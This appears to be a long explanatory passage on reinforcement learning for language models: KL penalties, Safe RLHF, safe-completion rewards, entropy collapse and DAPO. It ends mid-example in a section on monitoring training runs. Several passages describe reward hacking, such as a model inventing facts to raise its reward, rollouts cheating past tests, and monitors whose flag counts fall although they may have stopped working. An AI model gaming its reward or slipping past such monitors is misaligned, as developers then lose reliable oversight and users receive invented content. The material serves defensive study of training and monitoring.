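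The ratio is also a crude measure. At ε = 0.1, a token with a probability of 0.1% can rise only to 0.11%, while one at 90% can rise to 99%, which cuts the combined probability of all other tokens from 10% to 1%. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) argues that this restricts rare, often exploratory tokens too much and common ones too little. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the absolute change in the policy's probabilities, and block an update only when that change already exceeds a limit and the update would increase it. With a limit of 5 percentage points, the rare token could rise to 5.1% and the common one to 95%. They report faster and more stable training than with GRPO.

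### The disagreement over KL penalties

Many recipes for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, leave out the KL penalty. Lambert's main explanation is that programs check the answers in this kind of training, and these checks are much harder to over-optimize than a reward model. Without that risk, the penalty mostly slows learning. GLM-5's developers removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI's recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 don't use a reference model at all.

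Lambert adds that in long agent tasks, the policy can differ too much from the one that produced the rollouts even if it stays close to the original model, so the penalty limits the wrong kind of drift. The mismatch arises because a rollout can take more than 20 turns, begin under one version of the weights and end under another, and come from software that computes slightly different probabilities from the training software. In TMax, a recipe for training agents that Lambert worked on, training became unstable in tasks with more than ten turns but not in those with fewer than five. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team set β to 0.

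The penalty makes little difference in some experiments. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics using GRPO. Average accuracy rose from 41.5% to 53.4% with the penalty and to 54.0% without it.

Other results favour keeping the penalty. *APO* (2025) trained a model that reads images as well as text. Without the penalty, the model learned faster at first, but its reasoning scores later declined, and it did worse on general tests throughout. The paper attributes this to forgetting. Lambert cites a study in which KL divergence from the original model predicted forgetting very well (R² = 0.96). The same study also gives a reason to drop the penalty, because it found that RL tends to settle on solutions close to the original model even without one.

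*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without a KL term when reward was rare and came only at the end of a task. But the models were trained from scratch, and the KL term measured distance from the policy that had just produced the rollouts. The results therefore support Lambert's concern about recent drift more than the use of a permanent anchor.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) kept a KL penalty but varied its strength by subject, and found that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics. Varying the penalty this way seems the most sensible approach given the evidence as a whole. A model can easily earn hearts and thumbs-up from users for the wrong reasons, but it is hard to exploit a program that checks a sum, so the case for a penalty is much stronger when training on user feedback. However, none of these experiments tested a penalty in that setting.

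Even a strict limit on average distance can miss a dangerous change. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks for help with a crime, and the policy goes from refusing 99% of these requests to granting 99% of them. The KL divergence on those prompts is 4.5, but the average over all prompts rises by only 0.00045. A developer has to measure harm directly to notice such a change.

### Constrained RL and Safe RLHF

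Constrained RL gives harm its own score, called the cost, and maximizes reward while keeping average cost below a limit. Software turns this into an ordinary training problem with a multiplier λ:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \Big[\,\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}[c]-\tau\right)\Big]$$

Here c is the cost of an answer and τ is the limit on average cost. If the average cost exceeds τ, λ rises and harm gets more weight in the next update. If it is below τ, λ falls and training can focus on helpfulness.

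Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied this method to language models. They asked paid raters to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, because the more helpful of two answers can also be the more harmful, as with a detailed answer to a question about committing murder. Raters marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violations. They agreed more often on the separate questions (69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety) than on a single overall preference (62%).

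An ordinary reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learned from the harm rankings and safety labels to give harmful answers positive scores and safe ones negative scores. Without the safety labels, its scores could have shown which of two answers was more harmful but not whether either was acceptable, so a limit on those scores would have had no clear meaning.

After each step, the software updates the multiplier according to

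$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\left(\bar c-\tau\right)$$

where c̄ is a moving average of recent costs and α sets the speed. In the second round, the researchers used τ = −3, α = 0.04 and a starting λ of 0.5. Suppose the average cost is −1, which is on the safe side of zero but 2 above the limit. Then ln λ increases by 0.04 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.04, and λ rises to 0.52. Because the method divides the update by 1 + λ, the cost's share of it goes from 33.3% to 34.2%. If the average cost stayed at −1 for ten updates, λ would reach 0.82 and the cost's share 45%.

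Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot model, in three rounds with fresh ratings. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%. Human raters also found the final model more helpful, by 364 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means they would prefer its answers to the original's about 89% of the time.

The multiplier accounts for only part of the improvement, because the researchers also added prompts in the second and third rounds that had exposed faults in earlier versions. A fairer test of the multiplier is their comparison with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. In theory, a well-chosen fixed weight should often give the same result as the multiplier, so the multiplier's main practical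 benefit may be that developers don't have to search for that weight.

Two later papers try to reduce the computation Safe RLHF needs to train a reward model, a cost model and the policy. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) keeps the original update rule and extends the method to models that take images as input.

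Other methods change what the limit covers or when it applies. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the model writes its answer, without changing the model's weights. It also describes HC-RLHF, a 2025 method that requires high statistical confidence that the policy meets its limit. Suppose the limit is −3 and a sample has an average cost of −3.2 with a standard error of 0.5. The sample average is below the limit, but the true average could easily be −2.5, so the policy would pass an ordinary check and fail one that requires 95% confidence.

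### Safety rules and safe completions

A developer can also build safety into the reward for each answer. OpenAI's 2024 method, Rule-Based Rewards, breaks the company's content policy into separate clauses and gives feedback on each. For a request that the model should refuse, the rules might require it to decline clearly, avoid lecturing the user and leave out dangerous details. The developer can see which rule an answer broke, but the score covers only what the rules cover. If the developer simply adds this score to the reward for helpfulness, a sufficiently helpful answer can make up for breaking a rule.

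OpenAI's newer method, safe-completion training, multiplies the two scores instead. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues developed it because earlier models learned to judge the user's intent and then either comply or refuse (*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, 2025). For example, OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details when a question about igniting a firework material sounded like an engineering problem, but refused to give the same information when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

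The reward for an answer is now

$$r=h\cdot s$$

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation gets a safety score of 0 and a minor one something in between. An answer can earn helpfulness directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives. The table compares multiplication with a weighted sum, using invented scores for four answers to a dangerous request.

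| Answer | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Sum (h + 0.3s) | Product (h × s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dangerous instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Overview with one detail too many | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

With the sum, the dangerous instructions score higher than either refusal. With the product, the dangerous instructions score 0, and a useful refusal scores four times as much as a bare one. But the overview with a minor violation still scores highest, so the product rules out trading safety for helpfulness only when the violation is severe. A developer who also wants to exclude minor violations has to score them close to 0.

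Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two otherwise matching models, one to refuse and one with safe completions. Outside reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy judged both models' answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the other model. They also found the safe-completion model more helpful on 53% of prompts and less helpful on 30%. The safe-completion model's share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower.

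The released models differed more. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with safe completions. Its automatic grader rated GPT-5's reasoning version 9 percentage points safer than o3 on ambiguous prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 is also newer and more capable than o3, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from safe completions.

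Some of the measured gain in helpfulness also comes from the grading scale. The automatic grader gave a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with alternatives a higher one, and the new training rewarded offering alternatives. The human comparison is better evidence, although OpenAI ran that too. In the matched experiment, Yuan and colleagues also found slightly more violations on malicious prompts about illicit activities, though they think these violations were probably minor. Later work such as *ALTSTEER* (2026) tries to make refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

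### Why an average can hide severe harm

A limit on average cost lets very safe answers offset very harmful ones. Suppose a harmless answer has a cost of −5, a severely harmful one has a cost of +20, and the limit is −3. If a share p of answers is severely harmful, the average is −5 + 25p, so the policy can meet the limit with up to 8% severely harmful answers. If training then lowers the cost of harmless answers to −6, the permitted share rises to 11.5%, even though nobody benefits from harmless answers being rated safer.

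Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to meet the limit, but they applied it to the average instead because RL can't easily guarantee that every possible answer is safe. The product in safe-completion training applies to each answer separately, so a harmless recipe in one answer can't offset dangerous instructions in another. But it only lowers the reward for harmful answers and sets no maximum on how often they may occur.

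A developer can set that maximum directly, for instance by requiring that no more than one answer in 1,000 has a positive cost. This stops the compensation, but counts a rude remark and a bomb recipe as equal violations. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes severity into account. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), a paper on RL in general, defines it as the average cost of the worst share ε of outcomes:

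$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C)=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_{1-\varepsilon}^{1}Q_C(q)\,dq$$

where Q_C(q) is the cost that a share q of answers does not exceed. If the limit of −3 applies to the worst 10% of answers instead of all of them, the permitted share of severely harmful answers in the example falls from 8% to 0.8%. It isn't zero, because harmless answers within the worst 10% can still compensate for harmful ones. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related approach that maximizes reward on the worst answers to each prompt, with no separate cost.

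Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole range of costs with the reference model's. Ideally, the new policy would be no more likely than the reference to exceed any given cost. The limit they train with is looser, because it adds up the improvements and ignores anything that gets worse. They required a total improvement of 10, so a policy that improves 99% of the cost range by 11 points meets the limit with 10.9, even if its worst 1% has become more harmful. They prove a guarantee for the case where nothing gets worse, and report that any worsening usually shrinks towards zero during training.

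Chittepu and colleagues tested several versions on a model with 3 billion parameters. The version that focused on CVaR gave safe answers 97% of the time, against 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the starting model, but the cost model that judged safety was the same one used in training. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. The CVaR version also had a higher average cost and lower helpfulness scores. The researchers suggest this trade-off could be worthwhile in medicine or law.

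Rare harm is also difficult to measure during training. If one answer in 10,000 is severely harmful, a batch of 1,000 contains none about 90% of the time, so the software has nothing to correct. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), another general RL paper, finds that both simple counts and CVaR estimates break down when violations are this rare. It instead bounds the violation rate using the average and spread of all the costs, which can give a warning before any violation appears. But the bound is cautious. With an average cost of −5 and a standard deviation of 2, it guarantees only that fewer than 14% of answers have a positive cost.

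A stricter limit also makes the cost model's mistakes matter more. In Safe RLHF, the cost model trained on all three rounds of data correctly classified 86% of answers as safe or harmful. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is severely harmful, and a much better cost model catches all of these but wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. It would flag about 11 answers in every 1,000, and about ten of them would be harmless. Training against the worst 1% would then mostly teach the language model to avoid harmless answers that look dangerous.

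## Keeping rollouts diverse

A policy can stay within every limit on how far training moves it and still end up giving nearly the same answer each time it attempts a prompt. GRPO then has little to learn from, because a group of answers that all receive the same reward gives no training signal.

### When a group gives no signal

For a prompt with success rate p and a group of G rollouts, the probability of getting at least one pass and one failure is

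$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

If a model solves a prompt 5% of the time, all 16 rollouts in a group fail with probability 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. At a 1% success rate, all 16 fail 85% of the time, and an even chance of at least one success requires 69 rollouts. Easy prompts have a similar problem, since at a 95% success rate all 16 rollouts succeed 44% of the time. At 50%, almost every group contains both successes and failures.

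The average success rate can stay the same while rollouts lose variety. Suppose a policy solves each of 100 prompts half the time, so that almost every group contains both passes and failures. If it later always solves 50 of them and never solves the other 50, its average is still 50%, but no group gives any signal.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced *DAPO*, a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. They found that the share of prompts on which every rollout was correct kept rising during training, so each batch contained fewer useful groups and the updates became noisier.

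A policy that fails on nearly every rollout can get stuck. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, describe a run in which a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. The model had started writing until it hit the length limit, and the share of responses with an answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because nearly every rollout failed, most updates had no differences in reward to learn from, and accuracy stayed near zero.

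### How entropy collapses

The usual measure of variety is token entropy:

$$H=-\sum_v \pi(v)\ln\pi(v)$$

where π(v) is the probability of each possible next token v. If two tokens each have a 50% chance, the entropy is 0.69. If one has 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.06. The quantity e^H converts this into an equivalent number of equally likely choices, which is 2 in the first case and 1.06 in the second. In a GRPO run that *ReflectRL* (2026) reports, average entropy fell from 0.97 to below 0.03 by step 250, or from about 2.6 choices per token to 1.03.

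Entropy falls because the policy samples its favourite answers most often, so they get the most reinforcement. Suppose it solves a problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 30% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. The average reward is 0.9, so both methods have an advantage of +0.1 before any division by the standard deviation. The basic policy-gradient update changes each option's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage. Treating each method as a single choice, one large update (a step size of 10) has this effect:

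| | Before | Advantage | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60% | +0.1 | 71% |
| Method B | 30% | +0.1 | 26% |
| Wrong answer | 10% | −0.9 | 3% |

Method B becomes less common although it is just as correct as method A. In the next round, the policy samples B less often, and the gap widens again.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, express the same process as a covariance:

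$$\Delta H\approx-\operatorname{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\ln\pi(v),\,\Delta z(v)\big)$$

Here Δz(v) is the change in a token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Entropy falls if likely tokens get the largest increases, and rises if a rare token turns out well and gets a large increase. When Yu and colleagues applied the formula to successive checkpoints, it predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases.

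Training on rewarded tokens, those with positive advantages, causes most of the loss of entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model without the tokens that had negative advantages, and its entropy ended at 0.015, compared with 0.88 for a copy trained without the tokens that had positive advantages. *UloRL* (2025) attributes the loss more narrowly to rewarded tokens that the model already predicts with high probability. Entropy rose when training left them out.

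### Does performance depend on spending entropy?

Cui and colleagues found that accuracy R in ordinary runs followed

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

with a and b fitted to each setting. For example, with a = 20 and b = 70, accuracy is 16% at H = 1, 37% at H = 0.5 and 50% at H = 0. The policy gains accuracy by giving up entropy, and once none is left, accuracy can't rise above b − a. *Entropy Collapse*, a set of notes on the paper, gives a sense of the speed: the first 200 steps used up 73% of the entropy and produced 76% of the total gain.

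The formula describes runs without entropy control, so the relationship it gives between entropy and accuracy isn't fixed. When Jin and colleagues held entropy near its starting value, accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose and ended higher than in the run whose entropy collapsed. Yu and colleagues compared six training methods at two model sizes and found that the methods' ranking by entropy didn't match their ranking by accuracy. GTPO, one of the six, drove entropy almost to zero early on, but its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test set, about the same as GRPO's 71.8%.

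Collapse did have an effect that accuracy doesn't measure, which is that the model's confidence would be less useful to a developer deciding which answers to check. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO made the model more confident in both its right and wrong answers and narrowed the difference in confidence between them.

### Measuring what training has removed

High token entropy does not necessarily mean that rollouts are diverse, because it includes uncertainty over trivial choices, such as "so" or "therefore". It can also be high mainly because the model does not know how to proceed. Yu and colleagues found higher token entropy in failed rollouts than in successful ones for every model they compared, although for two of them the difference was within the margin of error.

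They also counted distinct solutions. A model sorted correct answers by their main strategy, and human reviewers audited the sorting. The researchers then calculated e^H over the strategies instead of the tokens. In the example above, methods A and B make up two thirds and one third of the correct answers before the update, equivalent to 1.89 equally common methods. After the update, the figure is 1.79, so the policy has kept 95% of its effective variety. In the real runs, the trained models kept between 84% and almost 100%.

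A third measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem with success rate p,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose one model always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 2% of the time. The first model's pass@1 and pass@256 are both 50%. The second model's are 2% and 99.4%. The first is better for someone who wants a single answer, but the second is better for someone who can check 256 answers automatically.

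At 3 billion parameters, GTPO's average accuracy across five tests was 24.0%, close to GRPO's 24.4%, but its pass@64 on MATH500 was 85.6%, against 93.0% for GRPO and 92.8% for the model before training. GTPO also kept the fewest strategies. Methods that kept more strategies tended to have a higher pass@64, but this comparison covers only five or six methods at each size, with one training run each.

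### DAPO's changes to clipping and sampling

*DAPO* raises the upper clipping ε from the usual 0.2 to 0.28, because the upper limit holds back rare tokens much more than common ones. It calls this change Clip-Higher. A token that starts at 1% probability and rises exactly to the limit in every batch would reach 11.8% after ten batches, compared with 6.2% under the usual limit. *DAPO* keeps the lower ε at 0.2, because loosening it would let training push rare tokens towards zero. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that both limits affect entropy even when the rewards are random, so a change in entropy doesn't prove that the policy has learned anything.

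The second change, dynamic sampling, discards groups in which all rollouts pass or all fail and keeps sampling new prompts until the batch is full. DAPO used batches of 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each. Filling a batch would take about 910 prompts if every prompt had a 5% success rate, and about 3,450 if the rate were 1%. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns about this extra computation, but the DAPO team found that training needed fewer steps and took no longer overall.

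The team added its changes to a 32-billion-parameter model's training one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024:

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore rollouts cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + Clip-Higher | 38% |
| + gradual penalty for excessive length | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

Dynamic sampling raised the AIME 2024 score the most, and Clip-Higher raised it by only 2 points. But each gain depends on which changes were already in place, and AIME 2024 has just 30 problems.

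Dynamic sampling can also increase reward hacking. Suppose a faulty task has no honest solution and the policy cheats successfully 1% of the time. With 16 rollouts per group, 85% of the groups contain no successful cheat, so the filter discards them and refills the batch with groups that have mixed rewards. In the faulty task's remaining groups, only the cheats earn reward. The developer therefore needs to look for broken tasks among the prompts on which the policy almost always fails.

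### Entropy bonuses and limits on individual tokens

An entropy bonus adds αH to the training objective, where H is the policy's entropy and α is a weight. The weight is hard to choose because a small one has no effect and a large one makes entropy rise sharply. *DAPO* associates very high entropy with gibberish and repetition. An adaptive bonus switches on only when entropy is below a target, and its weight rises while entropy stays there. *PAEC* (2026) criticizes such bonuses because they raise entropy without determining where variety would be useful, such as at a reasoning step that may have several good continuations rather than at a digit in a sum, where only one is correct.

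Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, the two methods from Cui and colleagues, act only on the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Clip-Cov leaves those tokens out of the update, while KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a manual page for the training software, reports that a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.6% accuracy with GRPO, 38.8% with Clip-Higher and 40.6% with KL-Cov. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it reports 45.8%, 47.2% and 52.2%, respectively.

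Jin and colleagues independently tested these methods on a 7-billion-parameter model. The percentages are averages over five mathematics tests, and all the special methods used four updates per batch.

| Method | Token entropy | One attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.02 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.12 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
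| Clip-Higher | 0.54 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.31 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.21 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.20 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Entropy term in the advantage | 0.02 | 45.5% | 71.0% |

None of the methods changed single-attempt accuracy much, though Clip-Higher and KL-Cov lowered it slightly. The methods that raised entropy did better over 64 attempts, but so did plain GRPO when it made only one update per batch. Using fresh data for each update may therefore preserve variety about as well as most of these methods. The differences are small, and a single AIME problem changes the 64-attempt average by 0.7 points.

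The last row tests an idea from *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which gave uncertain tokens a larger advantage and reported better reasoning. Jin and colleagues found that this made the collapse slightly worse. One likely reason is that extra reinforcement makes an uncertain choice more certain, which can be useful. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) found that successes with high entropy were harder to repeat, and proposes reinforcing the uncertain steps in successful attempts while concentrating penalties on the confident steps in failed ones.

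Clip-Cov has also had mixed results elsewhere. It was the most accurate of Yu and colleagues' six methods at 3 billion parameters, but a Clip-Cov run at 7 billion parameters collapsed to 0.2%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical failures in RL, describes a Clip-Cov run that did well early but whose response length later collapsed. A run without Clip-Cov kept its entropy, but its accuracy zigzagged.

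Some researchers do the opposite and reward low entropy, which can improve reasoning without labelled answers. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) warns that this can drive a model into repetitive loops.

### Rewarding different good answers

A developer can reward variety by making similar answers share credit. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct, three by one method and one by another. Each of the three could earn 1/3 and the fourth could earn 1, which would make the rarer method more common. This requires a grader that can tell whether two methods differ. If renaming variables counts as a new method, the policy can earn the extra reward without changing its approach. Sharing credit also gives a larger reward to a rare exploit that gets a wrong answer past the correctness check, so the scheme should apply only to answers that pass a strict check.

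Other methods train for pass@k, so that a set of attempts succeeds if any one of them does. For a single prompt, this multiplies the ordinary update by

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With k = 8, the multiplier is 5.6 for a prompt with a 5% success rate and 0.06 for one with a 50% success rate, so training concentrates on hard prompts. This slows the loss of variety on easier prompts, but doesn't favour one correct method over another. A GRPO group in which every attempt fails still provides no training signal.

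The choice of prompts also affects rollout diversity. Jin and colleagues found that training sets with more similar problems usually led to lower entropy. But a set of 616 problems produced about the same accuracy as the full set of 17,000, so a developer looking only at accuracy might not notice the difference in entropy. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) combines dynamic sampling with larger advantages for difficult prompts. The right difficulty changes as the policy improves, and prompt difficulty can also affect how often the model hacks its reward.

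### The dispute over whether RL narrows a model

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts on the Minerva mathematics test, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. The pattern appeared in mathematics, programming and questions about images.

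Lucky guesses could explain some of this in mathematics, because a model that tries hundreds of answers may hit the right number by accident. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The original model had at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model had one for 23. In programming, lucky guesses are very unlikely because the code must pass a set of tests.

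Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model more reliably find solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. They found that the original model already gave reasonable probability to the trained model's solutions, but that training on a stronger model's answers did extend what a model could solve. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from arithmetic, where RL changed the model's outputs but not its internal representations of reasoning errors.

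Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, and its true success rate is close to that, it will almost certainly solve it within 256. Further training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it can make the policy less varied and stop it from solving other problems. In their run, the share of training on problems the model solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16% to 64%. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

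They also found that standard training made some previously unsolved problems solvable but made a larger number unsolvable. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests. GRPO would discard groups in which every attempt failed, so this approach needs a method that can learn from failures without a success to compare them with. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the order of training problems can also help a model get past its original limits.

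Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Chen and colleagues call a problem unsolvable if the original model failed it 256 times, but a model with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would fail that many times in a row 77% of the time. Some of the newly solved problems may therefore have been rare successes that became common. The DAPO team reports that its model began to check and revise its own reasoning, which it had almost never done at the start. This behaviour may also have been rare rather than new, since Yue and colleagues found such behaviour in original models when they sampled enough answers. The distinction matters little to users, because a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts is practically useless without RL.

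The evidence that ordinary RL can remove abilities is stronger than the evidence that it can't add any. Even Chen and colleagues, who defend RL, measured a loss. Jin and colleagues found that the loss can appear outside the training subject. After GRPO on mathematics alone, their model solved more mathematics problems in 64 attempts, but its 64-attempt score on following instructions fell from 80.5% to 70.4%, even though its average score on that task rose. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests reporting which problems the original model solved and the trained one lost, since an average can hide them. All these experiments used open models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how much variety the largest commercial runs lose.

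### Exploration when each user sees one answer

GRPO uses a group of attempts at the same prompt, which live training lacks. A company could create such a group by having the model write several drafts, showing the user one and scoring the rest with a reward model. But only one draft would get a human reaction, and the other scores would contain the reward model's errors.

Another option is to compare the answer with answers to similar requests from other users. Suppose an attempt to reorganize a large program earns 0.3, while similar attempts average 0.2 and all requests average 0.6. Its advantage is +0.1 against similar requests but −0.3 against the overall average, so using the overall average in training would make the model less likely to give a good answer to a hard request. Narrower categories make the comparison fairer but leave fewer examples in each. A company can also show some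 users two answers and ask which is better. This keeps the request and the user the same for both answers, but the user has to read twice as much.

Live training also provides data only on behaviour that users encounter. If Composer stopped asking clarifying questions, Cursor's live data would contain no sessions that could show when asking helps. Variety also helps engineers find faults. OpenAI traced the cause of its models' goblin mentions by comparing rollouts for the same task that did and didn't mention goblins, which would have been impossible if every rollout had mentioned them. Variety also helps serve users who want different things. If 60% of people prefer a brief answer and 40% a detailed one, a policy that can't tell them apart gets the most reward by always being brief, and the other 40% never get the detail they want.

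Exploration can leave more users dissatisfied. Suppose a chatbot satisfies 80% of users, and the company has it try an unusual approach in 5% of answers, which satisfies only 60%. Overall satisfaction falls by one percentage point, or 10,000 more dissatisfied users per million answers. If the new approach satisfied 82% instead, the company would need roughly 6,000 answers of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the improvement, assuming every user gave feedback. It would need far more in a real product, where few users rate answers.

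A company can reduce bad answers by lowering the sampling temperature, which makes likely choices even likelier. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results. If we again treat each method as a single choice, the updated policy's probabilities in the first example would go from 71%, 26% and 3% to 88%, 12% and 0.1%, so wrong answers would almost disappear. But if the likeliest answer were wrong, a lower temperature would make it more common. Lowering the temperature would also remove much of the variety from the live data, which would no longer match the policy at its training temperature.

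Exploration is also riskier for agents than for chatbots because an agent's unusual command can delete a customer's files. A company can let the policy try unusual commands in simulation, where the company can restore any deleted files.

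## Monitoring a training run

Even in simulation, a company has to notice when training starts rewarding the wrong behaviour, so engineers track several measurements throughout a run and read some of the rollouts.

### What engineers watch

| Measurement | Warning sign | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and held-out quality | Reward rises while scores on separate tests stay flat or fall | The tests are too few to show a small gain |
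| Response length | A sudden rise, with many responses cut off at the limit | A batch of harder prompts |
| Entropy | A steep fall towards zero, or a sharp rise | The policy has mastered the easier prompts |
| KL divergence from the starting model | A jump within a few steps | A new kind of task has entered the mix |
| Tool errors | More failed or malformed calls, especially on hard tasks | An outage, or a tool whose format has changed |
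| Sampled transcripts | Work aimed at the tests instead of the task | Odd wording that doesn't affect the result |

Reward is the easiest of these to misread. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes a model trained to write short biographies. Its reward combined the number of facts, the share of facts that a checker could confirm, and writing quality, with double weight on the number of facts. During training, the average reward on test prompts rose from 1.26 to 2.42, while the share of confirmed facts fell from 23% to 11%. Even with equal weights, the average reward would have risen from 0.96 to 1.46. Seeing that the model was inventing facts required tracking each part of the reward separately.

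Held-out scores are also noisy. The same researchers used 238 test problems for a programming task. If a model solves 20% of them with one attempt each, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so a fall of 3 points between two checkpoints is weak evidence of a real decline. Watching more measurements creates more false alarms. If 20 independent measurements each raise a false alarm in 1% of checks, about 18% of checks will produce at least one. A change in several measurements at once is a better reason to investigate, as when length, format and accuracy changed together in the collapsed mathematics run described earlier.

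Reading transcripts can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but only if they are fairly common. If a trick appears in one rollout in 100, an engineer who reads 300 rollouts has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it appears in one in 10,000, she would have to read about 30,000 for the same chance.

Developers can have models do most of this reading. OpenAI's goblin audit worked only once somebody had a word to search for. Wong and colleagues automated the search for such clues. An AI agent compared rollouts from their training runs with a control set and proposed features that distinguished them. After the agent merged duplicates, 80 features remained. The researchers removed 8 by hand, and another model checked a sample of rollouts for the rest. Individual features correlated only weakly with a monitor's mistakes (at most 0.17), so the method is better for helping reviewers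 decide where to look than for identifying hacks.

Developers can also count how often a monitor flags a rollout. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking flags for misaligned behaviour across training steps and using them to help decide whether to continue or modify training. A falling count can mean better behaviour, fewer false alarms or a monitor that no longer works, and a developer has to read unflagged rollouts to find out which. In one of Wong's runs, a monitor flagged about 60% of rollouts at the start and almost none by the end, although the model never hacked its reward and every flag was a false alarm.

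### What a flag can trigger

A flag can lead to a penalty, removal of the rollout from training, human review or a pause in the run. Software can penalize or remove every flagged rollout immediately.

For example, suppose that a working program earns 0.5 and passing the tests earns another 3. In a group of four attempts, one solves the problem, one cheats its way past the tests and two fail. If a monitor flags only the cheat, GRPO produces these advantages:

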